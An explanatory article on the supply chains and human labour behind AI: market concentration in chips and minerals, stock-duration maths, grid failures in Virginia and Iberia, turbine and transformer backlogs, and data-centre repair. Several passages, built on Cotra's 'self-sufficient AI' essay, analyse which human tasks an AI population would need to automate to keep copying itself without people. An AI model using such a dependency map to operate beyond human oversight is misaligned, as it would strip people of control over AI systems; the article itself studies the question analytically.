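# The human-maintained infrastructure behind AI: power, materials, chips, transport, measurement, finance and repair

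## What AI runs on, and how to tell which parts are fragile

The infrastructure behind artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the computers that run AI systems, the power plants, factories, mines and transport routes that those computers need, and the people who keep all of it working. An AI model is software, and it can only run on a processor that has power, cooling and a network connection. Processors also wear out. Every answer from a chatbot therefore depends on the work of electricians, chip engineers, refinery operators, ship crews and many others.

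Nearly every layer of this infrastructure depends on some firm or place that would be hard to do without. It is easy to make an alarming list of them, but harder to say which ones matter, how soon losing them would matter, and what the loss would affect.

### From a query to a mine

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels over optical fibre to a data centre, where one or more servers compute a reply on accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Technicians there replace failed parts and maintain the cooling and backup power. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), such sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, with fast and large swings in load. Grid operators have to match generation to that load from moment to moment, while line crews repair damage from storms and age.

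The accelerators came from a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, where process engineers keep adjusting the machines so that enough of the chips work. Chipmaking can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development figures cited by Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Toolmakers build the fab's machines and send service engineers to install and mend them. Earlier in the supply chain, refinery operators run the furnaces and chemical baths that bring materials to the required purity, and mining crews drill, blast and haul the ore. Much of the metal is ordinary, such as the aluminium and copper that servers contain in bulk. *Expert Assessment* (2025) lists tin, tantalum, tungsten and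 gold among the metals in AI electronics, but notes that few data exist on what AI data centres in particular contain.

Drivers, sailors and cargo handlers move goods between these layers, and cable crews keep the data moving. Metrologists, or measurement specialists, calibrate the instruments that fab engineers and grid operators use to check whether their systems are working properly. Bankers, insurers and purchasing staff make sure that the work is paid for and that orders arrive in a sensible sequence.

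The infrastructure behind AI runs from mines up to chatbots, but the lower layers also depend on the higher ones. Mines run on electricity, grids rely on control equipment full of chips, and chip fabs need both mines and grids. These loops matter most during a recovery, when each part may need another to restart first.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how much of the supply of something comes from a few firms, sites or countries. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares, in percent.

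HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a hypothetical market where three suppliers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, squaring and adding the shares gives an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single supplier gives 10,000, the maximum, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, about 2.6 for the three suppliers above. United States competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

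Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the layers behind AI on this scale. The table gives some of the scores, as of July 2026, and the equal-supplier figure calculated from each. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory stacked beside an accelerator, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns.

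| Market | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
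| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

By these scores, the markets nearest the user are the least concentrated, and the physical inputs are far more concentrated. However, the packaging, cobalt, rare-earth and graphite figures are lower bounds that contain no information beyond the leading share, because each is that share squared, with nothing added for the other suppliers. The model figure comes from a single platform that routes queries to different providers.

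Some rows count firms and others count countries, so packaging and rare-earth processing face different dangers even though both score 8,100. A country's output may come from many separate plants. No single accident would stop them all, but a single export order could. A bad enough accident or a bankruptcy might stop a single firm's output.

### When concentration makes a supply fragile

A concentrated supply is fragile only if buffers are short, substitutes are poor and replacement is slow. A buffer is the stock or spare capacity that keeps a process going after supply stops, and it is best measured by how long it lasts. Replacement time is how long it takes to restore the lost supply or bring a substitute into use. When all three conditions hold, the supplier is a single point of failure, meaning that its loss stops everything that depends on it. A country's only doorknob maker would not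 be one, because if it closed overnight, existing doors would still open, carpenters could fit latches to new ones, and another firm would be making doorknobs within a few months.

Akimitsu's evidence shows how much the two rankings can differ. Gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, has one of the highest scores in the table, and no other material replaces it in its main uses. But gallium is not mined on its own. Producers recover it as a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western refiners process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. To do so, they would need to add a recovery circuit to existing plants. Tungsten mining scores only 6,242 and rare-earth processing 8,100, yet Akimitsu singles out these two as the minerals for which nobody could quickly engineer a way around an interruption. The usual alternative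 to a rare-earth magnet is about a tenth as strong, and tungsten's substitutes only reduce the amount of tungsten needed.

Substitutes that look equivalent on paper often are not. Gallium nitride transistors, which help convert electricity efficiently on its way to the processors, are an example. According to *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026), engineers who switch to a nominally identical transistor from a second supplier may have to change the driving circuit, the board layout, the protection thresholds or the thermal contact. They must then qualify both the part and the power converter around it, so the substitute is usable only after a delay.

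Price gives little warning of any of this. As Akimitsu points out, a one percent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by one percent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Suppose an input makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold and the fab uses as much as before, the chip costs 0.9 percent more, which is too little to stop production. But if the input doesn't arrive, the fab can't make the chip. Marciniak similarly observes that a cheap chemical can hold up a whole fab if it must be exceptionally pure and customers take a long time to approve a new source.

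### How long a stock lasts

Suppose a fab, or a whole industry, holds a stock of some material equal to S months of normal use. It then loses a share l of its supply. By using less or finding other sources it makes up a share c of normal use. Each month the stock has to cover the difference, l − c, so it lasts

T = S / (l − c)

months. With illustrative numbers, a stock of 6 months, half the supply lost and a tenth saved or replaced, T = 6 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 15 months. If c is at least as large as l, the stock never runs out.

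The answer depends heavily on c. With no saving, the same stock lasts 12 months, and with c at 0.4 it lasts 60. If the whole supply disappears and c stays at 0.1, it lasts under 7. If T is shorter than the time needed to restore the supply, the stock runs out first. For example, if restoring the supply takes 24 months and the stock lasts 15, users must spend 9 months relying on the half that still arrives plus whatever they have managed to save or replace.

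The formula somewhat overestimates T, because it assumes that savings and substitutes begin on the first day. Suppose instead that the tenth arrives only after 10 months of qualification work. By then 5 of the 6 months of stock have gone, the remaining month's worth lasts another 2.5 months, and T falls from 15 months to 12.5. The formula also assumes that every firm can draw on the stock, but a firm can use a competitor's stock only if the competitor agrees to sell it.

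Another problem with c is that replacing part of a lost supply depends on a second supplier still operating, and sometimes it isn't. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) reconstructs Ecuador's supply network firm by firm and compares the damage from joint failures with the sum of the damage from the same failures one at a time. In the worst case, the joint damage was 257 times larger because firms that could have replaced one another failed together. Only 0.14 percent of pairs amplified the damage more than fourfold. Ecuador's economy is not much like the chip industry, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the mechanism plausibly does, in which case checking suppliers one by one can miss the worst combinations.

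### Keeping, replacing, expanding

Whether a supply is fragile also depends on what people want from the computers. The easiest aim is to keep the existing ones running, which takes electricity, cooling, a network, some spare parts and someone to fit them. Replacing computers as they wear out is harder because it also requires fabs, toolmakers and refineries. Adding more computers is harder still, because it requires all of these industries at a larger scale, plus new buildings, power plants and grid connections, which take a long time to complete. Akimitsu reports that a new generator in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

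Losing ASML would not affect tonight's queries. It would seriously hinder expansion almost at once, but replacement only after some years, because the computers already in service act as a buffer. Losing a regional grid would instead affect tonight's queries first.

People currently provide for all three aims. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, named the situation in which people would no longer need to. *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, such that if every human suddenly died the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Her account follows the same steps. The systems would first have to stay powered, which means repairing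 and eventually replacing their equipment, and then make more copies. More efficient software might allow extra copies on the same hardware for a while, but growth would eventually require new chips and power plants.

The definition requires machines to do the work, as well as be able to do it. If people still run a power station that an AI system could run through robots, the population does not count as self-sufficient. The definition also requires what engineers call closure, the ability of a production system to supply its own parts, materials and labour. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years, while others think it is much further off.

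### What the 2026 maps measured

In 2026 several groups tried to chart the industries behind AI, using quite different measures. Akimitsu measured market shares, while Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) counted business relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for 36 developers of large AI models, month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every business tie described in the resulting documents. Over 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations. Stricter filtering left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties, most of them partnerships, supply arrangements and investments. The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. Another 4 had sources that they could no longer check, and 1 had the wrong status.

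The ties that the map records are therefore mostly real, but counting them can understate how concentrated a sector is. Cen and colleagues computed the same concentration index as Akimitsu, but used each firm's share of documented relationships instead of its market share. For computing hardware they got 0.054, or 540 on the scale used above, which is equivalent to about 18 equal firms. In the same sector, Akimitsu finds a sole supplier of EUV machines and a near-monopoly in packaging. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. ASML is also missing from their list of the ten hardware organisations with the most links across different clusters of the network. A firm with few customers and no rivals generates few news stories, so a map built from news stories will tend to make it look minor. Coverage is also densest around the model developers,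 where the search began, and they are far from the refineries in the supply chain.

In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) extracted 76,207 risks and opportunities from the public documents of five firms along the chip supply chain. Trade restrictions were the dominant risk across the companies. The automated ranking of risks agreed only moderately with expert judgment, with an average correlation of 0.55. Companies also choose what to disclose, so an annual report may never mention that a dozen technicians are nearing retirement. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) credits Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger with mapping the supply chain from extraction to electronic waste, but objects that their map connects the stages of the chain and not the problems within them, which often compete.

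None of these maps shows the work people do. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that people are key parts of the chain but use organisations as their unit of analysis, and Akimitsu doesn't count workers or stocks. Marciniak notes that the link between a toolmaker and a fab involves service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment of the process. A map of firms shows all of this as a single line, whether the job takes two engineers or two hundred.

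The percentage of a job that machines can do also doesn't show where the remaining work must be done. In Cotra and Lee's published conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that if a machine can do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the rest. He also doubts that textbooks and intact machines would be enough to restart the world's fabs without the people who know which settings each machine needs. Cotra asks for a detailed map of what humans and robots each do at every step of AI production, which the market shares and business ties charted so far do not provide.

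Such a map has to record, for each task, who does it, which supplier, site or part it depends on, how it has failed, how long recovery took, and how much of it machines already do. It makes sense to order the tasks by how soon neglecting them would stop the computers, which puts electricity first.

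## Keeping the electricity on

The wires of an electric grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. Some of the work of matching supply to demand takes seconds, and some, such as building a power station, takes years. Machines already do almost all of the fastest work, and people do a larger share of the slower work. There are exceptions, and in Spain in 2025 one of them, a slow manual step, contributed to Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years.

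### From seconds to years

Most large generators on a grid spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. When a power station fails, the other generators cover for it briefly by giving up some of the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down. When a large customer disappears, they speed up. The initial rate of change is

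df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where df/dt is the change in frequency per second, f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is generation minus load just after the loss, and S is the combined rating of the running generators, in the same unit as ΔP. H, the inertia constant, is the energy in the spinning machines divided by S. It comes out in seconds, and it measures how long the machines could supply their full output from rotation alone. The 2 appears because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1 percent drop in speed releases about 2 percent of the energy.

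Suppose a 60 Hz grid has 100 GW of generators running and an H of 4 seconds. If it loses 1.5 GW of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 100), or about 0.11 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would be half a hertz too low in under five seconds, and many grids would then be close to cutting off customers.

Because no operator could react that quickly, each large generator has a governor, a device that measures the machine's speed and admits more steam, gas or water when it drops. Engineers call this primary response. Over the next few minutes, a central computer adjusts selected power stations to bring the frequency back to normal, and operators then call up slower reserves so that the fast ones are free for the next failure. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect customers in a fixed order. In April 2025, Portugal disconnected pumping stations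 first, then customers with interruptible supply, then low-priority parts of the local networks, according to INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute.

Dispatch, the job of deciding which power stations run and how hard, works over minutes. Software calculates the schedule and sends most of the instructions. Operators supervise the software, correct it when a forecast or measurement is wrong, and telephone power stations when something unusual happens.

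Over a period of hours, people have to arrange fuel deliveries and switch lines in and out of service. Arranging deliveries matters most for gas plants, which usually keep little or no gas on site. Before a crew can touch a high-voltage line, control-room staff reroute the power, and field workers lock the switches open and connect the line to earth. A computer can check these steps for mistakes, but a person still has to attach the earthing cable.

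Maintenance is spread over months. Plant engineers open up turbines, test relays and sample transformer oil, while line crews replace worn fittings and cut back trees. New power stations and lines take years to build, and almost all of that work is manual or at least needs people on site.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Grid planners have traditionally worried about losing a large power station, but data centres have made it possible to lose a comparable amount of load at once. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid in the zone served by Dominion, the main electricity company in Virginia. The official account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.

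A lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds, as it should. It then tried to switch the line back on, because most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. The controls made three attempts, staggered at each end of the line, so the area had six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault, the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for a few hundredths of a second.

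The data centres were disconnected by their own equipment, not the utility's. Computers and cooling systems tolerate voltage dips badly, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, usually batteries that take over instantly and last until a backup generator starts. After a single dip, most battery systems return the load to the grid automatically. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and a person typically has to switch the load back.

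Many of the sites also had a control that counted voltage dips. After three within a minute, it moved the whole load to backup power until somebody manually reconnected it. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to lower it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

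The incident did no serious harm, and each automatic system did what its owner had set it up to do. The trouble came from how the utility's repeated reclosing interacted with the customers' dip-counting, which the grid's operators had not anticipated. NERC points out that reconnection is also risky. If 1,500 MW of demand came back without warning, operators would suddenly be short of generation.

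A larger event followed two years later, on the morning of 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). It was the largest such event that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had seen. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, presented with Wharton's, a conductor had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because of overheating caused by incorrectly tightened bolts on a nearby connection. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect.

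The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes by turning power stations down. The data centres returned within half an hour. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres, "They should not disconnect from the grid." PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances, and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. American regulators have ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of 2026. Rules on how deep and long a voltage dip data centres must tolerate should follow in 2027.

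Neither event directly threatened the AI systems, because the data centres disconnected to protect them. But protecting individual data centres this way can make the shared grid less stable, and the effect grows as data centres cluster together.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Bialek (2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million. The cause was excessive voltage, which had never before started a blackout in Europe, and the standard defences did little against it.

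Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between the fields of lines and equipment without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it and raise the voltage, so a grid can have too much reactive power on a mild, sunny day.

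A 49-member expert panel investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page report. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth between regions of the grid. French and Spanish operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures worked, but they also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

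From 12:32 the voltage rose faster. Large Spanish wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. The rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so their absorption fell too. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss removed more absorption and pushed the voltage higher, which disconnected the next plants. The lines to France opened at 12:33:21, and three seconds later the system had collapsed.

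Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers when voltage is already too high can reduce the load on the lines and push voltage higher still. More inertia, a popular remedy, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe either, according to the panel's simulations.

Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These are coils that absorb reactive power, and operators in Spain switched them in and out by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling voltage down, and had no time to reconnect them in the 27 seconds between the Granada failure and the collapse. In Virginia in 2026, the last corrective steps in Dominion's log, switching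 in two reactors, came two and a half to three and a half minutes after the first loss of load. That was soon enough there but would have been far too late in Spain. The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors.

Many people blamed renewable energy, and the behaviour of wind and solar plants was certainly part of the cause. However, the fixed proportion was a Spanish rule, not a technical limit of solar power, and the expert panel wants plants to respond to voltage instead. Several large conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand. Spain also let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times, the level at which some generators no longer had to stay connected. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* treats the event as a failure of systems and processes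 for managing well-known problems. That seems right, and it means that preventing another blackout depends heavily on routine work such as checking relay settings at hundreds of sites.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start. A steam plant, for example, has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate power. Restarting a grid therefore begins with the few plants that can start alone, called black-start plants, or with power from a neighbouring grid. Hydroelectric stations make good black-start plants because a small battery or diesel generator is enough to open their water gates.

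1. Operators work out which equipment is dead or damaged, and open circuit breakers so that the first generator will not have to feed a whole region.
2. Plant staff start a black-start unit, or operators energise a line from a neighbouring grid that still has power.
3. Operators extend the live area to another power station, so that it can start its own pumps and fans.
4. They connect customers in small blocks to balance the rising generation. The result is an electrical island, a small grid running on its own.
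5. They match the frequency, voltage and timing of two islands before closing the breaker between them.
6. With more generation connected and the islands joined, they restore the remaining customers.

Step 4 is delicate because the island is so small. Suppose, again for illustration, that an island on a 50 Hz grid has 0.5 GW of generators running and an H of 4 seconds. Connecting a block of customers that uses 20 MW makes the island's frequency fall at 50 × 0.02 / (2 × 4 × 0.5), or 0.25 Hz per second. That is more than twice as fast as the fall from losing 1.5 GW in the earlier example. Rooftop solar makes this step harder because panels can start up without the operator's instruction when their street gets power back.

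ENTSO-E (2025) records that the first line from France to Spain was live again within minutes, at 12:44, and the link from Morocco at 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric stations were starting up on their own. Several of the power islands these stations tried to build failed, including those in Galicia and Toledo, and operators had to re-energise these areas from neighbouring ones. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. A line from Spain reached the Portuguese grid at 18:36 and sped up the restoration. Portugal's transmission grid was complete at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, according to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025), 99.95 percent of demand was back.

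Telephones were another weak point. The grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of local network companies and power stations failed when people most needed to agree on what to switch on next. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for such systems, realistic black-start tests every three years, and joint training exercises.

A machine system that restarted a grid by itself would need communications that survive the blackout, reliable readings of which breakers are open, control over plants belonging to many companies, and a way to deal with generators that fail to start. At present, a failed start usually means sending an engineer. The calculations are probably easier than meeting these needs, but operators restart a whole grid so rarely that they get little practice, and software is seldom tested in a real restart.

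### Turbines and transformers

Replacing or expanding the grid takes heavy equipment with long waiting lists, most clearly large gas turbines. Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and GE Vernova took 90 percent of orders for heavy-duty turbines over the last decade, according to an analysis cited in pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026). Even if the three had equal shares, the market's concentration index would be at least 2,700, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

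GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas turbines on order or reserved at the end of September 2026, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). That is roughly six years of work at the company's output of about 20 GW a year, the figure given in Dünya's *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı* (2026). Jaffe (2026) reports backlogs of 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW of large turbines at Mitsubishi, and says that GE Vernova was scheduling deliveries for 2031.

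Estimates of the wait for a gas turbine vary with the model and the date. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021, and expects it to start falling by 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) includes that figure, along with waits of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines. The United States Department of Energy (DOE) says the wait is up to seven years, and pv magazine says up to eight.

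The scarcest parts are rotor forgings and the blades in the hottest section. Each rotor starts as a very large metal forging, which few plants in the world can make. The most demanding blades are each grown as a single crystal of metal, because hot metal tends to fail at the boundaries between crystals. In Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, experts at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, say that makers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted those parts on site later. Finding another forging supplier may not help much, because the existing suppliers already serve several turbine makers.

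Old turbines need the same parts as new ones. Many machines installed around 2000 are now due for major overhauls, so repairs compete with new turbines for blades and for the people who fit them. This competition could limit the existing power supply as well as its expansion. Owners are responding by reusing and repairing more parts, which also requires skilled labour.

High prices haven't solved the shortage so far. Dünya reports that in PJM's auction for generating capacity in 2028–29, the price hit its cap and the grid still came up about 6.8 GW short. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* cites a Bloomberg finding that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would probably be late or cancelled, partly for lack of turbines. Turbine makers have reason to be careful about building factories, since they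 could end up with too many if the AI boom fades, but Mitsubishi still plans to double its capacity through 2028.

Every large power station and data centre needs power transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near the customer. Hitachi Energy makes large ones, as do Siemens Energy and GE Vernova, two of the three leading turbine makers. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports lead times of several years for large transformers, high-voltage switchgear and transmission cables.

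A transformer's core consists of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Steelmakers roll and heat it so that its crystals line up, which reduces the energy lost each time the magnetic field reverses. Ordinary steel would waste too much power as heat, and comparatively few mills make the best grades of electrical steel. Workers stack the sheets and wind insulated copper around them. Much of the winding on the largest units is skilled handwork because each customer's design differs. Workers then dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the whole unit at high voltage. A small winding error may show up only in the test, or years later. The finished transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving it requires its own planning.

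Large transformers are nearly single points of failure for the sites they serve. A substation with one transformer and no spare may be out of service until a replacement arrives, and a spare built for another site may have the wrong voltage or dimensions. A shared stock of spares helps most when utilities agree on standard designs.

### The people who build and mend it

In a column for Utility Dive, EPRI's Bobby Noble argues that turbine supply is limited by shortages of castings, factory space, assembly capacity and people, not by technology. Engineers and builders who can turn a delivered turbine into a working power station are also in short supply. Participants in the workshop behind the Oak Ridge report listed precision casting, coatings and repair engineering among the long-term gaps. Dünya adds welders, machinists and qualified contractors to the list.

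Employers compete for electricians and line workers because the same people may be able to wire a data centre, connect a solar farm or repair a storm-damaged line. An apprentice line worker typically trains for three or four years, so a utility that loses experienced crews cannot replace them quickly by raising wages unless it hires them away from another utility. Utilities lend one another crews after storms, but this works poorly when many regions need repairs at once.

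### Generating power on site

Some data-centre developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own supply. They often choose turbines derived from jet engines, which are smaller and quicker to obtain. Some have bought refurbished jet engines, pv magazine reports. EPRI experts say developers mostly compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, the size utilities use to meet peak demand. On-site generation can therefore move the shortage to other customers.

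| Supply | What the data centre no longer depends on | What it depends on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Its own power station, fuel and plant staff | Distant lines, substations, power stations and control rooms |
| On-site gas turbines | A grid connection and the lines behind it | Gas deliveries, turbine parts, mechanics and spare units |
| Batteries | Outside power for minutes or hours | A source to recharge them, and replacement cells and electronics |
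| Solar panels | Fuel deliveries | Daylight, land, and batteries or backup generators |

A grid's great advantage is that many customers share the same spare capacity. Suppose a data centre needs 100 MW and runs on 25 MW turbines. Four are enough when all of them are working. To keep running with one turbine in overhaul and another broken, it needs six, or 50 percent more capacity than it uses. A large grid can cover the same two outages with a tiny fraction of its generators. A data centre that keeps its grid connection as a backup can buy fewer spare turbines, but it still depends on the grid.

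Solar panels need no fuel deliveries and have no moving parts to overhaul, apart from any tracking motors. But the same 100 MW data centre uses 2,400 MWh a day, so it needs 400 MW of panels if they average a quarter of their rated output. With eight hours of useful sun a day, batteries have to supply 1,600 MWh for the other 16 hours, before losses. Two very dark days could require most of another 4,800 MWh of storage, or a backup generator with its own fuel and mechanics. pv magazine concludes that solar and storage can fill some of the gap but are not a straightforward swap for gas. Solar might still be the better choice for a system trying to run without people, because the system could tolerate a slow loss of panels much better than an interruption in its gas supply.

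### What runs unattended, and what needs a crew

Many hydroelectric stations, wind farms, solar farms and substations normally have nobody on site. Controllers start, stop and adjust them remotely, and automatic equipment handles ordinary disturbances. In the Virginia incident of July 2026, relays cut off the faulty line within about a twentieth of a second, and capacitor banks disconnected automatically when the voltage rose too high. More remote control and better settings could automate much of what operators still do in normal conditions, including the reactor switching that came too late in Spain.

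Repair is much harder to automate. After the Virginia line failed, Dominion had the remaining bolts on it inspected and the sleeves on the other conductors X-rayed. Switching could not have reattached the loose conductor. A robot crew would have to reach the fitting, handle a heavy cable under tension, join it properly and check the result, at a site that might be muddy or blocked by a fallen tree. It would also need the right spare part delivered to the site. Turbine overhauls and transformer replacements require cranes, clean working conditions and precise alignment, and old plants all differ somewhat from one another.

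Human crews make mistakes too, and the fault in Virginia apparently began with one. A machine that recorded the torque on every bolt might have prevented it, and an infrared camera might have spotted the hot connection before it failed. These tools reduce the number of repairs, but a crew still has to climb the tower to make the rest.

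## Repairing and replacing the machines in a data centre

A large data centre nearly always contains some broken machines, even when its power supply is perfect. Software handles most breakdowns within minutes by moving the work to another server. A technician usually has to repair the broken server, which often takes days. If the technicians left, the data centre could run for a while on its spare machines, but the pumps, switches and power equipment that all the servers share might fail long before most of the servers did.

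### From fault to repair

Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a server typically holds eight. To train a large model, thousands of GPUs each do part of every calculation and then exchange results, so one faulty GPU can hold up all the others.

Software does almost all of the fault detection. Monitoring programs watch temperatures, memory errors and network traffic, and the GPU's driver records a numbered code when something breaks. The difficult faults produce no code. Some servers merely slow down, while others suffer silent data corruption, in which a processor gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate by Google that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in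 which 32 of a model's two trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) suddenly became enormous. Engineers had to work out which server held those 32 and then test it. They traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

Once software has detected a fault, it moves the work elsewhere. A chatbot's operator can send queries to other servers. A training run has to stop and restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, with a spare server replacing the faulty one. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that used 60 servers and kept four spares, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean-run cluster with three spares for 60.

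Diagnosis starts with finding the faulty server. Meta's tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies the one the others are waiting for. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, it identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of cases. Engineers can then use the fault code to choose a first response. Lablup recorded ten GPU failures with codes, and Nvidia's recommended response to each was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. If that doesn't work, someone has to find the broken part.

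To replace a part, a technician finds the rack, disconnects the server from its power, network and any coolant hoses, and opens it. Some parts have to go back to the manufacturer. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

Before a repaired server returns to service, software runs demanding calculations on it and checks the results. If this test is too weak, faulty machines go back into use. On Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Some of these exclusions were only precautions, but the pattern suggests that a few machines kept returning to work without a lasting repair.

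### Optical links, coolant and power supplies

Much of a technician's work is on equipment around the processors. Longer network connections use optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. Software can detect a bad link, send traffic around it and issue a repair ticket giving the link's location. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians then repair the link in Microsoft's data centres. A technician first unplugs the transceiver, waits a few seconds and plugs it back in, which often fixes the fault. If the link fails again, a technician cleans and inspects the transceiver and the end of the cable, which may contain eight or more fibres. If the fault persists, a technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

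These repairs usually take days, or hours if they are urgent. They can also cause new faults, because a technician who pushes cables aside to reach one link may disturb neighbouring links. Microsoft does little preventive work on its hardware, partly for this reason.

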